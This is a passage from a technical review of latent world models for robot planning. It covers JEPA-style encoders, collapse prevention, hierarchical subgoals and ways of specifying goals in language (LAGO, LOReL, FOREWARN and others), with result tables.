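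The world model is differentiable, so a planner can also minimize the cost by gradient descent. This worked well on simple reaching tasks but failed in mazes and on Push-T, where the robot sometimes has to move away from the goal first and gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples widely enough to escape some of these minima.

The researchers combined the best choices in a new model and compared it with DINO-WM and with V-JEPA 2-AC, which they had retrained after fixing a bug in its rollout loss. On recorded videos of a Franka arm, the new model scored 48.2, V-JEPA 2-AC 42.9 and DINO-WM 39.4. The score measures how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones, not whether a robot completed a task. In a simulated kitchen, the new model placed objects successfully 30.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2-AC 33.1%, a difference within the margin of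 error. These results help in choosing components, but they don't show that the new model would do better on a physical robot.

### Training the encoder as well

A frozen encoder may represent many things that don't matter for control and miss some that do. An alternative is to train the encoder and the predictor together on robot data, but this can lead to collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same vector. The predictor is then always right, but the latents are useless.

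Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevented collapse with a single extra term in the loss:

loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of latents. SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every direction and incur a large penalty. The closest earlier method needed seven terms and six weights to balance them, while this one has only one weight to tune, λ.

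The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics card in a few hours and represents each frame by 192 numbers. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It also succeeded more often on Push-T, even though it uses one vector per image, which had worked badly with pretrained encoders. Training the encoder on the environment where it will be used presumably keeps the details that matter there. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated arm, and clearly better in a very simple two-room maze. Maes and colleagues suggest that the maze has too little variety for the vectors to follow a bell curve in 192 dimensions. They also list short planning horizons as a limitation.

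### When little of the frame moves

An object that covers only a few image patches, like the cup, can also cause problems during training. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a simulated benchmark in which a small disc pushes one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel solved 98% of trials on Push-T but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM.

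The researchers traced the failure to the encoder. With the same random actions, 0.64% of the image changed per prediction step on Push-T and 0.37% on SLIM, where the disc rarely hit anything. When so little changes, ignoring the disc and the objects increases the prediction error only slightly. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because it requires the latents to vary, but not necessarily with anything the robot can affect. The researchers couldn't recover the positions of the disc or the objects from the latents, and the predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The planning cost was therefore almost the same for every action.

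To fix this, the researchers added a training task. They train a small network to infer the action taken between two consecutive latents, so the encoder must keep the information needed to identify that action. They also train the network to infer the action from predicted latents, and they discard it before planning.

| Task (success, %) | LeWorldModel | With the added task | Best fixed movement, ignoring the goal |
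|---|---|---|---|
| Move the disc to a zone | 0.7 | 99.0 | 12 |
| Push an object straight ahead | 0.0 | 24.3 | 20 |
| Push an object that is off to one side | 0.3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| Push an object along a long diagonal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The repair almost fully restored control of the disc, but pushing remained weak. The 24.3% success rate for straight pushes is hardly better than always moving in one well-chosen direction. The 15.7% is better evidence of planning, because no fixed movement solved any of those scenes. A hand-written controller that knew the true positions solved the first three kinds of scene every time, so those tasks were feasible.

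Several controls support the explanation. Training with shuffled actions brought no benefit. Applying the added task only to the encoder's latents gave most of the gain, while applying it only to the predicted latents gave almost none. Changing the simulator so that more of the frame responded to actions raised the original model's success rate from 0.5% to 53.0%, but making the objects larger didn't help.

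On a real table the arm is large and always moving, so an encoder is unlikely to leave it out of the latents. But the encoder could leave out a cup that the arm seldom touches. Freezing a pretrained encoder only partly prevents this, since a version of the model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder solved 4.8% of SLIM trials.

### Straighter paths to the goal

Even if the latents contain everything relevant, the distance between them can mislead the planner. Suppose a robot's latents pass through (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1) as it fetches a cup and brings it back. The path is 7 units long, but its ends are only 1 unit apart. The first movement, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), increases the distance to the goal at (0, 1) from 1 to 1.4, so a planner with a short horizon rejects it. If the encoder mapped the same recording to a straight line, every movement would reduce the distance to the goal.

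Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, added a penalty for curved paths to the training loss. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) writes it as

penalty = average of (1 − cos(Δz_t, Δz_{t+1}))

where Δz_t is the change in the latent from one frame to the next. Continuing straight ahead costs 0, a right-angled turn costs 1 and reversing costs 2. Wang and colleagues found that straighter paths made the distance between latents a better measure of how far the robot still had to go. Planners that follow the slope of the cost became more stable and succeeded much more often.

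LeWorldModel's latent paths on Push-T became straighter during training even without a penalty for curvature. *Control-Geometry Straightening* reports that adding such a penalty made the paths even straighter and improved planning, most clearly in the cube and two-room tasks.

However, straight latent paths alone are not a reliable sign of a good planner. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWorldModel had the straightest paths of the models compared on the cube task but a lower success rate. Training another model to match its latents to the physical state made its paths less straight and its planning more successful. A latent that omits the cube can still follow a very straight path as the arm moves.

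### Planning at two levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* addresses the arm-and-cup problem more directly by having the planner produce the subgoals itself. It adds a second world model that predicts much larger steps. Each large step follows from a macro-action, a code of four numbers that stands for a whole series of ordinary actions. A small network learns these codes from recordings. Both world models use the same latents, so the output of one can serve as the goal of the other:

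1. The upper planner searches for a short sequence of macro-actions whose predicted end is closest to the goal image.
2. The first latent along that sequence becomes the subgoal.
3. The lower planner searches for ordinary actions that reach the subgoal.
4. The robot acts, takes a new picture and repeats both searches.

In the toy example, "go to the cup, then carry it to the plate" ends with a cost of 0, while going straight to the plate ends with a cost of 8. The upper planner scores only the end of each plan, so it chooses the first, even though the halfway point, with the gripper around the cup, has a cost of 68. That halfway point then becomes the lower planner's goal, much as a subgoal photograph would.

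| Task (success, %) | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0 | 70 |
| Real arm: pick up a box and place it | 0 | 60 |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| Unfamiliar mazes, most distant goals | 44 | 83 |

The real-arm rows compare V-JEPA 2-AC with and without the upper level. The lower level has the same architecture and training data in both cases, so the upper level is the likely cause of the gain. The 70% for the cup is close to the 80% that Assran and colleagues achieved with hand-made subgoal images, though the set-ups differed. In these trials, the robot also received the gripper's final pose as numbers, so the photograph was not the only description of the goal. Most failures were depth errors or near misses, perhaps because coarse subgoals lose the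 detail that a precise grasp needs.

For comparison, π0.5 succeeded with 68% of the cups and 36% of the boxes. It received a language instruction instead of a goal image, so the two systems had different information about the goal.

Two other designs change what the upper level does. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to predict the next subgoal latent from what the robot currently sees. This removes the need for a goal image, but the network learns from successful demonstrations, so the planner is less able to pursue goals that nobody has demonstrated. *H-JEPA* (2026) gives each level its own latents. The upper levels keep slow, predictable features and discard fast ones that they can't predict far ahead. This might give the arm's exact pose less weight, depending on which features they learn to discard. *H-JEPA* improved planning on recorded robot videos but had not yet been tested on a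 physical robot.

### The goal is still a photograph

Most of this work improves how a planner reaches a goal image, not how a person specifies the goal. Assran and colleagues list their reliance on image goals among the limitations of V-JEPA 2-AC. They write that for robots outside the lab, it may be "more natural to express goals in other forms", such as language. They leave connecting action-conditioned world models with language models for future work.

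*V-JEPA 2* also describes a possible solution, a model that turns an instruction into a point in V-JEPA 2-AC's latent space. The planner could then use that point in place of z_goal, with the same predictor, cost and search. The paper mentions a possible starting point in its separate experiments, where a language model answers questions about videos using the V-JEPA 2 encoder. *H-JEPA*, from October 2026, instead proposes connecting language to the upper levels of a hierarchy. If those levels discard fine detail, their latents may be closer to what a sentence specifies.

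*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that are hidden at the start. In one simulated task, a robot must drive to a fridge that may be behind it or around a corner. LeWorldModel predicts a single future, so it may predict that the fridge is where it usually stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel samples several possible futures, and its planning cost includes a bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes, which makes the robot more likely to look around. In the six episodes where less than half of the fridge was visible at first, the robot reached it five times with the bonus, once without it and never with LeWorldModel. When the fridge was almost fully visible, the bonus slightly reduced success, from 21 to 19 of 22 episodes.

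The robot in this experiment is not given the fridge's location, but its planner compares each predicted future with an image of what the robot should see when it arrives. In a real kitchen, someone would first have to go to the fridge and take that picture. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that goal images "may provide privileged information unavailable at deployment" and that language is a more natural way to specify many tasks. Like Assran and colleagues the year before, they leave language goals to future work.

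## Latent goals predicted from text, 2025 to 2026

Assran and colleagues proposed having a model predict a goal latent directly from an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". Unlike SuSIE and GIFT, this approach would not require generating a picture first. In 2026, researchers tested this idea in simulation.

### What the planner needs from a sentence

The predicted latent has to fit the current scene. If it represents a cup on a plate in some other kitchen, the planning cost also penalises differences between that kitchen and the robot's own, such as the table, lamp and spoon. The model that predicts the latent therefore needs the current camera image as well as the instruction.

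The planner then compares this target with latents from its world model, which contain errors that the latents of real frames don't. A measure of success that works on real frames may therefore not work on the world model's latents.

Even a perfect latent of the finished scene would help no more than a photograph of it, and a photograph was not enough for V-JEPA 2-AC to pick up and place a cup. A system therefore also has to predict intermediate goals from the instruction, and it needs a way to decide when the robot should move from one to the next.

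A sentence can also describe many end states, but z_goal is a single point. Either the model has to pick one acceptable outcome, or the planning cost has to be low for several.

### From video to text

For the video question answering that Assran and colleagues see as a possible starting point, they connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a large language model through a projector, a small network that converts latents into the kind of vector the language model normally receives for a word. Training had three stages:

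1. Train only the projector, on captioned images.
2. Train the whole model, with or without the encoder, on questions about images.
3. Continue with captions and questions for videos.

A controlled comparison tested four frozen encoders with the same language model and the same 18 million training examples. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.1 for Perception Encoder, 48.1 for SigLIP 2 and 45.7 for DINOv2. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 had learned from captioned images, while V-JEPA 2 had learned from video without any text.

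They then used 88.5 million examples and a language model with eight billion parameters. PerceptionLM was the best earlier model of that size.

| Benchmark | Main subject | V-JEPA 2 | PerceptionLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | Memory, physics, meaning | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| MVP | Physics, with pairs of very similar videos | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| TempCompass | Time and order | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| TemporalBench | Time and order | 36.7 | 28.3 |
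| TOMATO | Time and order | 40.3 | 33.2 |
| TVBench | General, including time | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| MVBench | General, often answerable from one frame | 73.5 | 77.1 |

A language model can evidently extract a lot of information from V-JEPA 2's latents, especially about motion. This is only partly encouraging for planning, because V-JEPA 2-AC encodes one frame at a time, so its goal latent contains no information about motion.

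The language model also can't supply the planner's goal latent, because it takes latents as input and outputs only words. Running it backwards wouldn't be enough, since "yes" is the right answer to "Is the cup on the plate?" for countless scenes, and the planner needs the one with this table, seen from this camera. The language model could instead answer that question for every predicted future, but V-JEPA 2-AC predicts thousands of futures before each action, and the language model has only learned to interpret latents of real frames.

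### Predicting the vector of an answer

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) answers a written question about a video with a vector instead of text. The model combines the question with the output of a frozen V-JEPA 2 video encoder, then predicts the vector that a text encoder gives to the right answer. Like GRIF, it is trained with the InfoNCE loss. A decoder turns the prediction into words only when someone needs to read them.

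Vectors are easier to use in a planner than sentences, because a program can compare two vectors with simple arithmetic. The model found the video that matched a description 63.7% of the time on average over eight datasets, compared with 58.1% for the best alternative. In another test, it received one image from before an action and one from after it, and had to pick the video of that action from four videos. It was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the best of the much larger models.

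VL-JEPA can connect a change in a scene with what caused it, but it predicts text from vision. It has no input for robot actions and can't produce the latent of a scene that doesn't exist yet. Grounded World Model (2026) avoids the need for such a latent by scoring imagined futures directly against the instruction.

### One predictor with two modes

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, went from text to latents. Their system, LAGO, uses one network π in two modes:

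ẑ_{t+1} = π(z_t, a_t)

ẑ_ρ = π(z_t, instruction, ρ)

When the network receives an action, it predicts the latent of the next frame, like any action-conditioned world model. When it receives an instruction and a completion value ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent of the scene once that fraction of the remaining task is complete.

Both modes start from the current latent, so the targets fit the scene. Both also predict latents in the space of the same frozen DINOv2 encoder, so the planner can compare predicted futures directly with language goals.

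To train the subgoal mode, Barbeau and colleagues take a recording with an instruction and pick a starting frame j and a later target frame k. If the recording has G frames, numbered from 0, then

ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j)

In a 21-frame recording numbered from 0, the last frame is frame 20. From frame 4, 16 frames remain and frame 12 is 8 frames away, so ρ = 8/16 = 0.5. From frame 12, ρ = 0.5 refers to frame 16, and ρ = 1 always refers to the last frame. Because ρ measures time rather than progress, ρ = 0.5 may refer to a scene where the cup hasn't moved yet, if the demonstrator spent half the recording lining up the gripper.

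Both modes use the squared distance between the predicted and the real latent as their loss, so a single batch can mix the two kinds of example. For each environment, the researchers collected 50,000 steps of interaction, mostly random movements, to teach the network what actions do. They also used 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions to teach it the subgoals. The subgoal training ignored the demonstrators' actions, so in principle it could use any video with a description of the task.

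### A cost that allows detours

Before each action, LAGO predicts five subgoals, with ρ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It predicts each one from the current frame, not from the previous subgoal, so that errors don't build up. The cross-entropy method then searches for a ten-step plan with a low cost:

J = Σ_k λ^k · (−τ log Σ_h exp(−d(ẑ_h, g_k)/τ))

Here ẑ_h is the latent the model predicts after h steps, g_k is the k-th subgoal, and d is their mean squared difference. A λ below 1 gives nearer subgoals more weight. The bracketed term is a soft minimum. At a low temperature τ, it nearly equals the smallest distance between the plan and the subgoal, so a plan only has to pass close to each subgoal at some point. At a high temperature, every step of the plan counts.

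For example, suppose one two-step plan is 0.1 away from a subgoal at its first step and 0.9 away at its second, while another is 0.4 away at both. Lower costs are better, and they can be negative because only their ranking matters.

| Temperature τ | Cost of passing close by | Cost of staying 0.4 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.29 |

With the temperature τ set to 1, the planner chooses the plan that never gets near the subgoal. A plan that visits several subgoals in turn is far from most of them at any given moment, so a high temperature penalises detours. In Kingdom, a simulated grid world with obstacles, the success rate at a distance of ten steps fell from 80% with τ = 0.01 to 10% with τ = 0.1 and zero with τ = 0.3.

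The number of subgoals mattered just as much. In the same test, success was 0% with one subgoal, 40% with three and 78% with five. A single subgoal is the predicted latent of the finished scene, so predicting only a final goal from the instruction did not work at this distance.

### Where LAGO worked

Barbeau and colleagues compared LAGO with planners given a goal image and with a behavioural cloning policy given the instruction and trained on the demonstrators' actions. In TwoRoom, a dot has to pass through a doorway to reach a given position. In Kingdom, a knight has to reach a place such as the tile to the left of a dragon. The layout changes every time, and stepping into water ends the attempt. In OGBench Cube, an arm moves a cube to a given position.

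Another experiment replaced LAGO's predicted subgoals with true ones. Before every decision, a program calculated the shortest path to the goal and rendered images of evenly spaced points along it. A further test gave the same true subgoals to DINO-WM, the planner that uses frozen DINOv2 latents.

| Task and distance (success, %) | DINO-WM, goal image | Cloning, instruction | LAGO | LAGO, true subgoals | DINO-WM, true subgoals |
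|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 200 steps | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kingdom, 6 steps | 29 | 56 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Kingdom, 10 steps | 10 | 30 | 84 | 98 | 88 |
| Kingdom, 14 steps | 0 | 10 | 39 | 76 | 46 |
| Kingdom, 18 steps | 0 | 1 | 8 | 39 | 15 |
| Cube, 0.08 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 94 | 99 |
| Cube, 0.2 | 3 | 45 | 55 | 46 | 44 |
| Cube, 0.3 | 0 | 45 | 29 | 32 | 20 |
| Cube, 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 11 | 20 | 9 |

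LAGO's lead over the goal-image planners is weak evidence that language works better than goal images. DINO-WM rose from 10% to 88% at ten steps in Kingdom when it received true subgoals, so most of the difference comes from having subgoals. LAGO learned its subgoals from 10,000 expert routes, which the goal-image planners used only as examples of single steps. The experiments don't test LAGO with a goal image in place of the sentence, which would have separated the effect of language from the effect of subgoals.

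The comparison with cloning is more informative because both methods received the same instructions and demonstrations. Cloning does equally well in TwoRoom, where the route is simple. In Kingdom, planning does much better, 84% against 30% at ten steps, probably because the planner can predict that a route leads into water. With the cube, cloning does better at the two longest distances, but the margin of error is about 11 points, so only the gap at 0.4 is clear. Barbeau and colleagues suspect that the world model predicts grasping badly, even though a simple rule closed the gripper for all the planners whenever it was near the cube.

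Replacing LAGO's predicted subgoals with true ones raises its success in Kingdom from 39% to 76% at 14 steps, so the predictions are a major weakness at that distance. At 18 steps, LAGO succeeds only 39% of the time even with true subgoals. It also does better than DINO-WM when both have true subgoals, which suggests that learning to predict subgoals made the network better at predicting the effects of actions.

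Other systems use a learned policy to help the search. *SAGE* (2026) generates latent subgoals, a second network proposes actions towards each one, and the world model checks and refines those actions. In *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026), the instruction affects only the proposed actions, and the planner still scores the results against an encoded goal.

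### Scoring pictures with a vision-language model

A planner can also measure how well each imagined future matches the sentence, without predicting a target. Barbeau and colleagues tested this with LIV, the encoder trained on kitchen videos, and PE-Core, a general vision-language encoder. They used the simulator to generate each plan's outcome, so both encoders scored correct images, an advantage over LAGO, which had to rely on its own predictions. OGBench Scene is a simulated tabletop with a drawer, a window and a cube.

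| Method (success, %) | Kingdom, 6 steps | OGBench Scene |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core | 6 | 0 |
| LIV | 9 | 13 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 53 | 49 |
| LAGO | 97 | 55 |

A goal six steps away is within the ten-step horizon, so the simulated plans could include successful ones, but the encoders mostly failed to identify them. PE-Core and the original LIV were probably trained on few images like these drawn knights and dragons, and fine-tuning LIV helped a lot. In OGBench Scene, the difference between fine-tuned LIV and LAGO is about as large as the margin of error. LAGO is therefore clearly better than encoders used without fine-tuning, but not always better than one trained on the same scenes.

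A larger model might score the images more accurately, but planning requires scoring thousands of them. Robo-Dopamine, a generative model that estimates progress on robot tasks, took 451 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for LAGO, so the researchers left it out of the planning tests.

### How much language LAGO understands

The TwoRoom and cube tasks use templates with barely any natural language, such as "move the cube to position [0.425, -0.100]", which test whether the network can read coordinates. Kingdom has 30 different goals, and its instructions require the network to find the dragon and the correct side of it. All the planning tests were in simulation, and the network needed thousands of labelled demonstrations from each environment.

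In a separate experiment, Barbeau and colleagues tested LAGO on reworded instructions. They trained it on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, and had a language model reword 18 instructions. For example, "put the moka pot on the stove" became "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner". LAGO predicted the latent of the finished scene, and the prediction counted as correct if the nearest of about nine candidate frames showed the right task completed. LAGO was correct for every original instruction, but for only 56.9% of the versions that differed most from the originals.

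Adding 310,000 clips of other robots, with descriptions but no action data, raised the score from 56.9% to 76.1%. A network about four times as large reached 87.4%. This is good evidence that LAGO can learn words from described video without action data. But the experiment didn't include planning, which is harder than choosing among nine frames because the latent has to be accurate enough to guide the arm.

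### Instructions in stages

Strohm and colleagues tried a lighter design in October 2026, using the world model they had repaired for SLIM, the benchmark where a disc pushes small objects. They froze this model and trained a separate network with 1.1 million parameters to turn the current image and a sentence into a goal latent. The training data contained 40,000 simulated scenes shown in stages, with a sentence for each stage, such as "Push the red object halfway toward the green zone".

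| What the planner received (success, %) | Moving the disc | Pushing straight ahead | Pushing an object off to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal image | 98 | 27 | 16 |
| Final goal sentence | 84 | 4 | 4 |
| Three stage sentences | 82 | 25 | 25 |
| Three stage images | 99 | 62 | 55 |

One sentence was enough to move the disc but hardly ever to push an object. With sentences describing each stage, pushing worked about as well as with a final goal image. Images of the same stages worked far better, so the latents predicted from text were much less useful than those from real images. LAGO needs only one sentence because it learns the stages from the timing of the demonstrations, while here a person or a language model has to write them.

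The network did learn what the colours referred to. When the two coloured zones were swapped, so that the wrong one was where the target usually is, the disc still ended closer to the zone named in the instruction in all 300 attempts. The network handled new vocabulary less well. With unfamiliar nouns in the stage sentences, success at pushing fell from 25% to 9% on one kind of task and 6% on the other.

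They also tested ways of deciding when a stage is over. Moving on every seven steps gave 33.4% success over all the tasks. A rule based only on latents did equally well, at 33.5%. It moved on when the distance to the stage's target had fallen to a tenth of its starting value, or hadn't reached a new low for three steps. Letting the simulator decide from the true positions gave only 21.5%. With that rule, most pushes never quite completed the halfway stage, so the planner never received the final sentence. Moving on from an unfinished stage soon enough apparently helps when the planner is this imprecise.

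None of these rules detects when the whole task is done; each attempt instead ended after 20 steps. LAGO's training never uses the last frame of a recording as a starting point, so it includes no example of staying put once the goal is reached. Strohm and colleagues did include such examples, by training their network to map the finished scene to itself.

### When several endings are right

Both systems predict one latent per request and learn mainly from squared error. If several endings are right, this loss favours their average, as it did in the blurred frames of early video models. For any prediction p, the expected error splits into two parts:

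E‖z − p‖² = E‖z − m‖² + ‖m − p‖²

Here m is the average of the latents that follow this image and sentence in the data. The prediction affects only the last term, which is zero when p = m. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives this derivation for JEPAs and notes that the average often falls in the empty space between valid answers. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) similarly concludes that predicting a single latent suits cases where the valid targets cluster around one point.

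Suppose the table holds two plates, and half the demonstrations of "put the cup on a plate" use each one. How much the average of their goal latents misleads the planner depends on what the latent encodes. If it is a single number for the cup's position, with the plates at −3 and 3, the average is 0, a position on the bare table between them. If it has one number each for the left plate, the right plate and the table, with a 1 where the cup is and 0 elsewhere, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with the table still at 0.

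| Imagined future | Squared distance, position | Squared distance, three places |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on either plate | 9 | 0.5 |
| Cup on the table between the plates | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cup out of view | not defined | 0.5 |

The planner puts the cup on the bare table if the latent encodes position. If the latent instead has separate numbers for each place, both plates score better than the bare table, but so would knocking the cup out of the camera's view. LAGO's grid of patches is closer to the second kind of latent, so averaging might harm it less than one would expect from the formula.

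This has been argued but not yet shown for language goals. Most of LAGO's tasks have one correct final position, but there may be several equally short routes to it. The average of two routes around a wall could lie inside the wall. Predicting new subgoals before each action should help, because once the robot has started along one route, most demonstrations that pass through the same place continue along it.

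Strohm and colleagues come closest to testing whether averaging explains the performance gap between sentences and goal images. They trained a similar network to predict the goal latent from a goal image instead of a sentence, and the planner did as well with the predicted latent as with the image itself. They therefore attribute the gap to the difficulty of turning a set of goal states into one latent. Averaging would produce such a gap, but so would misinterpreting the sentence.

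*FF-JEPA* compares a network that predicts one subgoal by squared error with a diffusion model, which can generate different subgoals from the same image. On Push-T, the diffusion model succeeded 96% of the time and the squared-error network 77% when the goal was 25 steps away, but the two were nearly equal from random starting positions, at 82% and 81%. The researchers suspect that the squared-error network did worse on the short task because it relies on past subgoals, which a short task doesn't provide. The gap probably didn't come from averaging several possible subgoals, since the block has only one correct final position.

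A model could also predict a distribution of latents, as *VJEPA* (2026) proposes. A planner could then sample several goals from it and measure the distance to the nearest one, which would approximate the ideal cost for a sentence. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) already represents an instruction by many latents. It generates 1,024 pictures for each instruction, encodes them with a newer V-JEPA 2 encoder and trains on random samples from the collection. However, it gives these latents to a policy, which doesn't need to measure their distance from an imagined future.

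## Imagined futures scored against an instruction, 2021 to 2026

A planner doesn't need a goal latent if it can directly score how well each imagined future fits the instruction. For "put the cup on a plate", a scoring model can give high scores to futures with the cup on either plate, so the planner doesn't aim for a misleading average of the two. The search stays the same, but the scoring model has to be accurate on predicted futures and fast enough to score many of them.

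### A classifier trained on labelled recordings

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, used a classifier to score imagined futures. Their system, LOReL, estimates R(o₀, o, ℓ), the probability that the change from a starting image o₀ to a later image o carries out the instruction ℓ. Like GRIF two years later, it uses both images.

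The classifier learns from three kinds of example:

- The start and end of a recording with its own instruction count as a success.
- The start and end of a recording with some other recording's instruction count as a failure.
- The end and start of a recording, in reverse order, count as a failure for its own instruction.

The loss is −log R for a success and −log(1 − R) for a failure. If the classifier gives 0.9 to a recording of a drawer opening, the loss is 0.1. If it also gives 0.9 to the reversed images, the loss is 2.3. The classifier therefore can't do well just by checking whether a drawer is in view.

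A separate video model, trained on all the recordings without using language, predicts the result of each candidate plan. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then searches for the plan with the highest R. Neither model has to imitate the recorded actions, so the recordings can come from a robot that moves badly or at random.

Nair and colleagues first tested LOReL on a simulated table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, using 50,000 recordings of random movements. A program generated the instructions from the simulator's true state. LOReL averaged 56% over six tasks, more than 25% better than a policy that imitated the labelled recordings. They also gave the planner true goal images. When the planner compared images by pixel error, it did no better than random movements, because it matched the arm's position and left the objects alone. When it used LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images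 look to people, it improved but stayed about 30% behind LOReL.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from the quality of the cost function. LOReL's classifier was trained on thousands of labelled changes in the same scene, while the two image distances were general-purpose measures. A goal-image planner with a distance trained on the robot's own data, like the one by Tian and colleagues, would have been a fairer baseline.

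LOReL encodes instructions with a frozen language model, which helped it handle new wordings. When nine volunteers rephrased the commands creatively, for example "spin nozzle left" for turning the tap, success fell from 56% to 46%. With the language part trained from scratch instead, success fell from 40% to 21%.

For a real Franka arm at a desk, they took 3,000 recordings from another project's reinforcement learning and paid people online to write 6,000 descriptions. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials per task:

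| Instruction | LOReL | LOReL without reversed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 9 | 3 |
| Open the right drawer | 4 | 0 |
| Move the stapler | 5 | 0 |
| Reach the marker | 7 | 7 |
| Reach the cabinet | 8 | 8 |

The reversed examples made no difference when the arm only had to reach something, but a large difference when an object had to move. This suggests that without them the classifier learned to recognise objects but not to track what happened to them.

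LOReL, like GRIF, has difficulty with instructions about manner, such as "close the drawer slowly". Nair and colleagues also note that goal images still have the advantage of needing no labels, and they leave combining goal images with language instructions to future work.

### Other ways to judge a future

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) directly compares scoring imagined futures with predicting a goal. It connects a world model to InternVideo2, a model that represents videos and sentences in one space. The GenRL method turns a sentence into a short sequence of target latents and trains a policy, inside the world model, to match them. One baseline instead converts each imagined state into the video-language space and uses its cosine similarity to the sentence as the reward.

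On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert, GenRL averaged 0.80 over 14 simulated tasks and the baseline averaged 0.70. Predicted targets therefore did better overall, although direct scoring won on one of the kitchen tasks. When Mazzaglia and colleagues built the baseline on a model that compares single images with text, its average fell to 0.30. This version scored 1.01 at making a simulated two-legged body stand but only 0.05 at making it run, compared with 0.70 for the video version. A single frame evidently doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the body is running.

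A vision-language model can also describe the futures in words and then choose between them. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system that does this for a real robot arm. A policy trained on demonstrations proposes 100 movements, which the system merges into six distinct ones. A latent world model predicts the sequence of latents that would follow from each. A fine-tuned vision-language model with 11 billion parameters describes each sequence in a sentence, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. The same model then picks a movement based on the six sentences and the instruction.

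This lets the user specify how to do a task. The original instruction for the cup task was to serve water to a guest, so the robot had to keep its fingers out of the cup. A new instruction warned that the handle was covered in oil, which made the rim the better choice. The table averages success over three tasks, with a cup, a bag of crisps and a fork:

| Method (success, %) | Original instructions | New instructions |
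|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20 | 40 |
| Classifier on predicted latents | 73 | 10 |
| Vision-language model picks from latents, no descriptions | 57 | 33 |
| FOREWARN | 73 | 70 |

The classifier learned which movements counted as successes under the original instructions and never received the sentence, so it kept choosing the oily handle. A classifier like LOReL's, which does receive the sentence, would have been a better test. The comparison with the third row is more informative because it suggests that putting the predictions into words helped the model apply a new criterion. Wu and colleagues wrote the training descriptions by hand. Each decision among only six candidates takes 3.7 seconds.

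*Semantic World Models* removes the separate prediction step. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, fine-tuned a vision-language model with three billion parameters to take an image and a series of actions and answer questions about the result. For each task, a person defines questions Q, desired answers A and weights w. A plan's score is

score(a) = Σ w_i · p(A_i | o, a, Q_i)

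Suppose the task is to push a star against a cube. The question "Will the gripper touch the star?" has weight 1, and "Will the star touch the cube?" has weight 2. A plan with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1. A plan with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.0, so the planner ranks it higher.

In simulation, searching with this score solved three simple tasks 97 to 100% of the time. For harder tasks, the model was too slow to score enough random candidates, so Berg and colleagues started from a movement proposed by a policy for the task and improved it using the slope of the score. This raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% in one set of tasks and from 45.3% to 76.0% in another. This method also did better than generating a future image and asking questions about the image. However, the training questions and answers came from the simulator's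 true object positions, which aren't available in a real kitchen.

*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) predicts future states as text, which a trained critic compares with the expected goal state. It plans the steps a person might follow in everyday activities seen on video, not the movements of a robot arm. Zidan and colleagues leave open whether such abstract predictions lose the spatial detail that precise manipulation needs.

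### Predicting inside a space that includes language

Most latent world models start with a visual space that must then be connected to language. *Grounded World Model* (GWM; Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a space that already represents both vision and language, and learns to predict the future within it. GWM uses Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an open model trained to find the video that matches a text.

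This embedding model has two parts. A vision encoder E turns a short clip into a grid of 1,620 latents. A readout B condenses the grid into a single vector of length 1, and can also produce such a vector from a sentence and the current camera image. Li and colleagues kept both parts frozen and trained only a predictor P, with 747 million parameters. To score a candidate movement, the system works as follows:

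1. A renderer draws the robot arm at five later moments of the movement, as it would appear from the camera. Everything except the arm is black.
2. E encodes the current camera image and the five drawings as one six-frame clip.
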